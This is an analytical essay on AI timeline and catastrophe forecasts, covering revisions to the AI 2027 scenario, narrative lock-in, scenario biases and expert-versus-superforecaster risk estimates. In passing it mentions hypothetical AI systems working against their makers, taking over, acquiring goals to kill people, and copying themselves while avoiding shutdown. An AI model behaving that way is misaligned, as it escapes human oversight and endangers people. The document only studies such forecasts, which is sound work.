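On 10 November, less than three months after the August update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

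The main cause of the revision was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which it judged to be five months ahead of the scenario. In August it had said that reality was moving more slowly than the scenario, but that assessment combined many measures, while the new one used only the speed-up from AI.

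Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. One response was to keep only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median for SAR of February 2027. But a result this surprising is evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model and thinks a better one would have given the result a 30% chance. Her odds on the old model should fall from 4:1 to about 1:2, which lowers her confidence in it to about 35%. The authors considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

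They also tried simpler methods that did not depend on the full model. Extrapolating research taste, the judgement used to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results, put SAR in July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028. There is still little direct evidence on research taste. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes an eight-task test in which the best model beat a baseline set by human experts, but the test did not cover choosing the problem.

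Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. The company may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. He calculates that doubling this computing power relative to trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He also distrusts the polls in which staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times, because even a speed-up of seven times would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models.

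He contrasts this with an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 40% of the team to keep the latest AI, which he converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is less damaging than it looks because OpenAI asked about keeping the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 figure excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its report contains no evidence on how quickly automated researchers could master other fields, where data may be slow to collect. Suppose two forecasters both give SAR a 60% chance in 2027. One thinks that if SAR arrives, TED-AI has a two-thirds chance of following before the end of the year, so she gives TED-AI 40%. The other puts that chance at one in ten and gives TED-AI 6%. The METR report can change both of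 their forecasts for SAR, but it should not change how likely they think TED-AI is to follow if SAR arrives.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks that many people who changed their forecasts after the METR report should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. But Naam finds that, in actual work at OpenAI, the length of internal tasks the company's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. The acceleration METR reported was at Anthropic, however, and Anthropic has not released comparable data on its staff's work.

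## How a fixed story can hold a forecast in place

Narrative lock-in occurs when a conclusion persists because it belongs to a familiar story, even though the evidence or definitions behind it have changed. It affects the people who write forecasts as well as those who report them. On 12 October 2026, the news article *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. His January median was December 2030, and in April he had moved it to an earlier date. The 2034 date fitted a story many readers already knew, in which AI enthusiasts were retreating from their boldest claims. Four weeks after the article appeared, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward.

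### How 2027 became 2034

The 2034 figure comes from January 2026 articles about the group's new model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has the same text as a Guardian story, reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. It gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, but mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some authors had longer timelines. TechCentral.ie repeated the comparison.

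The AI Futures Project objected that several such articles had compared the old modal year with model output based on Lifland's inputs, and had presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The group accepted some blame. Its website had explained whose inputs they were but showed Lifland's by default, and the group had not prominently displayed its old medians or new modal years. It has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

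Voss's seven-year delay has three parts. About one year comes from starting at the scenario's modal year instead of 2028, Kokotajlo's median when the scenario appeared. About two and a half years are the real change in Kokotajlo's median. The other three and a half come from using Lifland's inputs and from replacing AGI with superintelligence, a later milestone. Voss's article also gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, so it uses the same year for two different events.

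*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article from the business magazine Inc, wrongly claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, people die in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

Gary Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* drew a stronger conclusion from the revisions, that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". That term ends in January 2029, and a median of 2030 leaves a good deal of probability before then. Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. His revision gave reason to think an early arrival was less likely, but not that it was impossible.

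Sarma and colleagues interpreted the same revision much more calmly. They described it as a move from about 2027 to about 2030, slightly overstating it, and considered it small compared with the drop from the medians of 2050 or later that were common five years earlier. That seems the better reading for a government deciding whether to prepare, because the longer trend had changed the decision far more than the latest revision did.

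### The dispute over the title

The work of rewriting *AI 2027* kept its scenario in 2027 even though its lead author's forecast had moved. Kokotajlo explained under the forum post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that his median had reached 2028 before publication, but too late to rewrite the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. The team finished its timelines forecast late in the project and made few changes to the story in response.

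The front page had a footnote about the gap between the authors' medians and the scenario's date. Scott Alexander subtitled his launch post for Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But many people see a title and never see the footnote. When Kokotajlo appeared on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times in May 2025, the headline put "Total A.I. Domination" in 2027, although in the introduction the host said only that a machine god "may" be with us by then.

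Critics on the forums had two main complaints about the date. One critic thought that no number of disclaimers could help, because the document's graphs, citations and month-by-month detail made the team look more certain than it was. The critic also worried that if 2028 came without a disaster, people would dismiss AI safety as they had dismissed the 2012 apocalypse by 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern. He agreed that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer, or taken the time to rewrite the scenario with a later date.

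The team had surveyed its members on the name. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", named after his successful 2021 post about the years to 2026. With hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the final title. One reader replied that that title would have been misleading in another way, since the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence is like. Others defended "AI 2027" because it drew attention, or argued that "AI 2029" would have been no safer if progress stalled. Lifland said in the interview that people had focused on the year more than the team expected, but that many had rightly come to think AI could advance quickly.

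The defence of *AI 2027* succeeds on accuracy, because a scenario set in the most likely year is not wrong merely because the median is later. It is weaker on communication, as Lifland more or less conceded. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), also has a year in its title and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, stress that he regards it as a proposal and not a prediction. It would therefore be a mistake to cite it as evidence that he has moved his forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2040.

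### Why detail makes a story convincing

A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, although adding details can only make a story less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One of their studies took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

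One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. But the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension.

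The invasion raised the estimates because it gave a reason for the suspension. AI 2027 links many events in this way. For example, China steals the leading company's model, which intensifies the race and helps explain why a committee might vote to carry on despite signs that the AI is working against its makers. A reader may find the theft and the vote together more believable than the vote alone.

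Multiplying the probabilities of the steps shows how improbable the whole story is. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the scenario. Suppose a reader gives the pace of events a 20% chance, the theft 50%, the vote to carry on 60% and the AI's goals 15%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of all four is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.9%. The broader claim that AI could soon become dangerous may still be true, because many other paths lead to the same result. Marcus's original criticism, that events would almost certainly not go exactly as described, is true of any long scenario, and the authors would agree with it.

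Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. A reader of a scenario can likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures the company votes to continue, and in how many of those China has also stolen the model.

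### Inflated probabilities and excuses

Writing several scenarios doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts imagined different futures for countries such as Canada and Japan and worked out how each might come about. The experts then gave these futures higher probabilities. The probabilities added up to more than 100%, although only one of the futures could happen.

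The exercises had the greatest effect on the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were generally the better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, found it easier to dismiss futures that did not fit that idea. Foxes were more open to different possibilities, which usually helps a forecaster, but here it made them more likely to give each new story too much weight.

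Tetlock also studied what experts said when their forecasts failed. Some said they had been almost right. For example, an expert who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum, which Quebec's separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said that the event was still coming, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Experts whose forecasts had failed found such arguments more convincing than experts whose forecasts had succeeded did. They also changed their views less than their own earlier statements required.

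Any of these excuses can be true. Quebec, for example, came close to voting for independence. But experts used the excuses selectively, and those who had been right rarely admitted that they had almost been wrong. A fair test of an excuse is whether the forecaster would accept it from an opponent. Someone who says that a failed prediction is "only early" should also say how late the event can be before the prediction counts as wrong.

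AI 2027 has done fairly well by this standard. Lifland and colleagues quantified the delay by estimating how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. If that estimate had fallen every time a predicted date passed, it would have been little more than an excuse, but by August 2026 they had raised it, partly because they had changed the measures. Because they grade their own scenario, outsiders still need to check which predictions they drop and how they combine the rest.

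### Forecasts that change what they predict

A story can also keep a forecast in place by changing how people behave. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps. According to Gordon Moore, everyone in the industry knew that a company would fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace, so the forecast became more or less self-fulfilling.

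Forecasts of AGI can work the same way. If investors expect AGI soon, they pay for more chips and researchers, which may bring it sooner. They then have a financial reason to keep believing the forecast. Marcus thinks this has already gone badly wrong, and that American policy and much of the economy rest on a myth that the AI 2027 scenario helped to spread. But the timing doesn't support blaming the scenario for all of it. Stargate, a huge programme of AI data centres, began in January 2025, more than two months before AI 2027 appeared. Many executives had also been promising AGI for years, and they had their own commercial motives.

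A warning can help prevent the outcome it describes or help cause it, depending on how people respond. AI 2027 depicts a race with China as a cause of disaster. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. In a May 2025 interview, he said he did not know whether the United States should ever pause, because China might not pause too. A scenario meant to show the dangers of racing could therefore persuade some readers to race harder. Nobody has measured whether it changed any decision by Vance or the White House.

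These effects also make forecasts harder to score. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2030 if nobody slows development, and 20% if governments do. Governments then slow it, partly because of her warning, and AGI does not arrive. The result is little evidence for or against her 60%, because that forecast assumed nobody would slow development. She can fairly make this point if she published both numbers and said beforehand what would count as a slowdown. If she adds the condition afterwards, it is no better an excuse than the unforeseeable shock Tetlock describes.

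### Three stories and the evidence that could change them

Sceptics of AI forecasts can become attached to a story too. The AI 2027 account of rapid automation has two prominent rivals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the term "AGI" is vague, serves the interests of those who use it and distracts from present social problems.

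New evidence can change the dates in AI 2027 much more easily than the conclusion drawn from them. The AI Futures Project has revised the dates repeatedly and explained why, and anyone can enter a slower trend into its online model to see how much later AGI arrives. In January 2026 the project listed beliefs it had held since the scenario appeared, including that AGI and superintelligence might come soon and that people should therefore prepare. A median of 2028 or 2035 is compatible with those beliefs, and perhaps 2045 is too. Keeping the same conclusion across such different dates can be reasonable, since even a small chance of a disaster may justify precautions. But the project could make its position easier to test by stating how low the probability of AGI within ten years would have to fall before it stopped calling for urgent preparation.

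Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep improving quickly, so high scores on mathematics or programming tests are little evidence against their view. Evidence of rapid adoption would count against it, such as AI taking over whole occupations within a few years or a sharp rise in economic growth. They have named at least one outcome that would contradict their view. In a joint article with the AI 2027 authors in *Asterisk* in November 2025, they agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if someone built and deployed a strong form of AGI within the next decade. That concession gives little help in judging the next two or three years because it concerns the end of the process.

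Both sides of the dispute over AI adoption can explain the early economic evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. If AI has little effect on national statistics, this may mean that its influence will always be slow, or that companies are still reorganising before a large gain. They think the dispute may be difficult to settle gradually, and might end only when people see how systems much more capable than today's cope with regulation and office routines.

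In their article, Hanna and Bender name no observation that would change their minds. Part of their argument doesn't need one, because it is about whether companies now exploit a vague term, and an impressive new model would not make the term precise. But they also doubt that programs built to predict words can do work such as science on their own, and evidence can test that. If the mathematical results that OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 survive checking, they count against a broad version of this doubt, though not against Hanna and Bender's doubts about using AI to solve homelessness or climate change. The argument that "AGI" is a vague term cannot support a forecast that AI will not replace many workers soon.

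### What a concrete scenario can do

Given these risks, a forecaster might prefer to publish only probabilities. Lifland defends scenarios by arguing that vague statements are more likely to be true but teach less. He said people often say that AI could take over but don't work out how, whereas a concrete account gives readers something definite to dispute. He was disappointed that few readers wrote good alternatives. But titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found faults in the timelines model, and the team corrected it.

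Writing out the steps can expose a problem before any reader sees it. The team wanted its hopeful ending to work even if making AI safe took longer than a two- or three-month pause. Lifland said they tried for some time but could not write a realistic version, because it required too much cooperation between governments. Someone who had written only "governments slow down and researchers solve the problem" might not have noticed the difficulty. The failure may partly reflect what the team found easy to imagine.

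Lifland also described a problem with choosing the most likely event at every step. Suppose each month brings a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. A scenario built this way will contain none. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. A realistic scenario should therefore include some surprises, although any particular surprise is unlikely. Lifland thought that AI 2027 had probably included too few.

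People can check detailed predictions against events. Alexander thought Kokotajlo's 2021 post, written before ChatGPT existed, read like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. That is impressive, but people remember the post because it did well, and most forgotten scenarios from 2021 presumably did worse.

Grading can also mislead readers who see only the result. AI's effect on research speed had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, an AI 2027 author warned that readers could take the 17% figure for this effect to mean progress at 17% of the expected rate.

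### Probabilities, signposts and review dates

Publishing several scenarios with probabilities would have prevented some of the confusion over AI 2027. AI 2027 has two endings, partly so that readers would not think its authors too sure of one outcome. But both endings follow the same events until late 2027, so they show uncertainty about what happens after AI research is automated, but not about when it is automated. Adding a third scenario set in the mid-2030s, and giving each scenario a probability, would have shown both kinds of uncertainty.

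Tetlock's results suggest setting the probabilities before writing the stories, and leaving some probability for futures that nobody has described. If a group writes the stories first and then gives three mutually exclusive futures 40%, 50% and 60%, it can divide each by the total of 150% to get 27%, 33% and 40%. The probabilities then add up to 100%, but their proportions may still be wrong, because the group may have overestimated the most vivid story the most. Detailed scenarios also take a long time to write. AI 2027 took more than a year from first draft to publication, so a group could more easily write one long scenario and several one-page ones than several long ones.

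Signposts are observations that forecasters name in advance as reasons to change their minds. A useful signpost has a measure, a threshold and a date, and people with competing views must assign it different probabilities. Greenblatt's interim milestones for Anthropic's prediction are a good example. In a Redwood Research article, he gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all but wished the company had supplied intermediate predictions itself.

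Suppose the signpost is an AI system that reliably completes software projects of several weeks by the end of 2027. A supporter of AI 2027 might give this an 80% chance, a supporter of the normal-technology view 60%, and someone who expects current methods to stall 10%. If such a system appears by then, a reader evenly divided between AI 2027 and a stall should move to 89% for AI 2027. A reader evenly divided between AI 2027 and normal technology should move only to 57%, because supporters of both views thought it likely.

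An economic signpost would separate those two views better. Suppose American output per working hour has a 40% chance of growing by more than 5% in each of two consecutive years before 2032 if AI 2027 is right, and a 2% chance if the other view is right. If that growth happens, the evenly divided reader should raise her probability for AI 2027 to 95%, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 38%. But she may have to wait until 2032 to find out. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI comes in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before such disputes are settled. Governments therefore need early signposts for precautions that cannot wait, even if those signposts separate the two views less well.

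Forecasters should also prefer measurements to impressions when choosing signposts. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A signpost based on staff impressions would have indicated a speedup instead of a slowdown.

Review dates address the simpler problem of old forecasts that stay in circulation. Forecasters who review their numbers only after dramatic news will tend to miss slow changes and months when an expected event doesn't happen. Sarma and colleagues consider annual reviews too slow if AI may transform the economy in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project aims for roughly quarterly updates, and added a note to its January article directing readers to the April forecasts. Voss still used the January story in October, two updates later. An expiry date next to the forecast, such as "median December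 2030, as of January 2026, valid until April", would at least stay with the number when someone copies it.

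## Forecasts of catastrophe and disputes over what counts as bad

People who publish a probability of AI catastrophe often don't say which outcomes they mean. "Doom", the most popular word, has no agreed definition. Some people use it for human extinction, some for any future in which AI takes control away from people, and some for a future much worse than it could have been.

Whether an outcome counts as an "existential catastrophe" depends on what people value. The philosopher Toby Ord defines the term as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", so a forecaster has to decide which futures would fulfil that potential. If AI looked after everyone in comfort for ever and nobody could overrule it, some people would say that humanity had lost its potential and others that it had fulfilled it. "Disempowerment" is partly descriptive, since one can check who is able to overrule whom.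 But people rarely use the word when they hand over a chore and like the result, so it also expresses disapproval.

The statement "over 10% of people die within five years" mostly avoids this problem. Once someone has set the 10% threshold, a forecaster can tell whether deaths have exceeded it without judging what is good or bad.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but that must be a slip, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

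Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for the later dates the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The threshold for catastrophe is very high, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compared it with the disasters of recorded history. The Second World War, for example, killed about 3% of the world's population in six years.

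These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times as likely as extinction. The experts' probability of catastrophe was also 5.6 times the superforecasters'. The choice of definition therefore mattered as much as the choice of forecasters. Mistakenly comparing the experts' probability of catastrophe with the superforecasters' probability of extinction would make the two groups appear to differ 32-fold.

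The wording of a condition also affected the forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. This condition raised the median forecast from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. When the condition was instead a year in which world output exceeded its previous record by more than 15%, the superforecasters' median was again 1%, but the experts' was only 3%. Only 23 experts answered, so a few people could account for much of that difference.

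Forecasters give higher probabilities to more broadly defined events. Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, gave AI a 10% chance of causing one by 2120. The Samotsvety forecasters gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no earlier disaster. A takeover need not kill anyone, so this forecast does not contradict the tournament's 2.13%. Different views about AI probably explain some of the gap, but the published figures don't show how much.

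Hadshar also reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.088%. This is a reason to trust the lower figures only if the skill carries over to predicting the world. It may not, because the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them know and talk to.

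Although the forecast probability was low, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so 0.38% and 3% should not be treated as these groups' current views. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the experts were closer. But across 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their overall records so far give no reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

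### Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", combining two outcomes in one question. The median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. A third version of the question specified human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause, and the median was 10%.

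A disaster caused by uncontrollable AI cannot be more likely than a disaster caused by AI advances, because the second category includes the first. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the medians exaggerate the difference, but the mean was also higher for uncontrollable AI, at about 19% compared with 16%. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul.

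The word "similarly" also leaves a value judgement to each respondent. Those who think nothing compares with extinction will answer about extinction alone, while those who think a permanent loss of control would be about as bad will include many more futures. AI Impacts cannot separate the two groups afterwards, so its 5% is not a forecast of extinction or of any other single event.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

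The superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were still far apart after the tournament, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

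The institute picked people because they disagreed, so their median forecasts do not represent the opinion of any profession. But the participants put serious effort into the project, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well.

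The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which annual world output stays below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition contains no value words, though confirming a collapse would take at least a million years. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues sometimes call the same event "extinction" or "AI doom".

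The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this small change had causes other than the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had reacted to AI more seriously than these participants had expected, or because they had started to take regulation into account.

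Two other forecasts also changed because of the definition. A concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, which they now thought 10% likely. Their forecast might not have fallen at all if the question had been about loss of control. A sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that the definition covered a collapse that led to extinction long after 2100. They later lowered it to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that an economy of under $1 trillion implied the death of about 85% of humanity.

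### What the agreed tests could settle

The participants and the institute proposed about 250 "cruxes", events, usually by 2030, that would change people's minds about the risk. They made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. The most useful was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

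Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR reports these abilities, the sceptic would move to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, which widens the gap to 30.3 points. If it doesn't, they would move to 0.196% and 19.4%, which narrows it to 19.2. Combining their two forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR reports the abilities, so the expected gap is

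0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The best test they found would therefore reduce the disagreement of nearly 23 points by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues use a different measure of disagreement and put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. Most of the convergence would come from the case in which nothing happens, because the concerned participant would then worry less.

The sceptics could not consistently have expected to raise their forecasts much. A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later, so someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%. Some evidence would also have affected only one group. News that several well-known safety researchers had halved their own estimates would reassure the concerned group but leave most sceptics' forecasts unchanged. The median sceptic would not have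 changed their forecast on learning that AI had solved new mathematical problems, so results like those OpenAI announced in 2026 may have changed few sceptics' minds about catastrophe.

The exact wording of a question can reverse the direction of an update. Participants were asked whether world output would beat its previous record by more than 15% in some year by 2070. Ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower one, and four saw no connection. One concerned participant gave a 60% chance of catastrophe with the growth and 14% without it, because useful AI and dangerous AI have much in common. Another gave 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. That participant had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

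### A longer period and more ways to go wrong

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the population falling below half its 2023 level, and very low well-being caused by AI or by people misusing it. The institute measured well-being by how people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, and counted a score below 4 in the median country as very low. In 2020–22 the median country, Bolivia, scored about 5.7.

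| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

Broadening the outcomes while keeping the deadline at 2100 greatly reduced the ratio between the two groups' forecasts but widened the gap in percentage points. Only extending the deadline reduced both. The sceptics expected much of the risk to come after 2100, whereas the concerned group expected most of it before then.

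The 30% in the final row comes from the sceptics' median forecast of 70% that none of these things would happen. Their medians for the three periods, 7.6%, 12% and 20%, add up to almost 40%. The two figures can differ because the median forecast can come from a different person each time. The two groups' totals may therefore be even closer than the report's headline suggests.

The sceptics' 7.6% comes mostly from scenarios in which AI makes life very bad. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction in the survey were 0.03% or less, and their median for the loss of half the population was 1%. They gave 2.5% to AI making life very bad without anyone intending it, and 4% to people using AI to do so, for example by building a worldwide surveillance state. The concerned group's median for that last outcome was lower, at 2%. If the institute had asked only about deaths, it would have missed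 the outcomes these sceptics considered most likely.

Still, the dispute over extinction is a real disagreement about what will happen. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.02%, though both were forecasting the same plainly described event. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would acquire goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, how hard that would be and how well society would respond. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper, sorts the arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. It also traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to beliefs about causes. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but both studies suggest that better definitions would clear up some disputes about catastrophe without resolving the largest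 one.

### When 2% and 20% describe the same future

Values can also produce a large difference on their own. Imagine two forecasters, Ruth and Clara, who agree on the probability of every outcome by 2100:

| Outcome | Probability, for both | Catastrophe for Ruth? | Catastrophe for Clara? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| People live well but depend on AI permanently and cannot overrule it | 18% | No | Yes |
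| AI does most work and people can overrule it | 65% | No | No |
| Nobody builds AI this capable | 15% | No | No |

Ruth reports a 2% chance of catastrophe and Clara reports 20%, but they expect the same things and disagree only about whether permanent dependence would be a catastrophe. No experiment could therefore settle their disagreement, and a newspaper that presented Clara as ten times as pessimistic would be misleading. A third forecaster with the same table, who thinks there is a 50% chance that permanent dependence would be a catastrophe, could report 2% + 0.5 × 18%, or 11%.

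The same news will also affect Ruth's and Clara's forecasts of catastrophe differently. Suppose governments pass laws that keep essential services under human control, and both women lower the chance of permanent dependence from 18% to 8% and raise the chance that people can overrule AI by ten points. Clara's forecast of catastrophe falls from 20% to 10%, but Ruth's stays at 2% because she does not count permanent dependence as a catastrophe. Someone who saw only these forecasts might accuse Ruth of ignoring the laws, although she and Clara revised the chances of each future by the same amount.

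Clara's 20% can mislead even Clara when she chooses between precautions, because it combines two outcomes under one word without weighting them by how bad she thinks each would be. Suppose she thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as permanent dependence. One precaution would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, and another would cut the chance of dependence from 18% to 13%. The second lowers her 20% by five points and the first by only one, but by her values the first does twice as much good (1 × 10 against 5 × 1).

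### Should forecasters leave the judgement to readers?

Ruth and Clara's table is a good argument for publishing forecasts only of descriptive events. Readers can then apply their own values, and researchers can see whether two forecasters disagree about facts. These forecasts can also be scored if they specify a date and people are still alive to check the outcome.

Deciding whether even a plainly described event has occurred takes some judgement, though not necessarily moral judgement. In the question about the death of 60% of humanity, AI counted as a cause if the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. One sceptic expected AI to be so widespread later in the century that almost any disaster on that scale, except an asteroid strike, would meet this test. A forecaster who reads "cause" more narrowly would give a lower probability.

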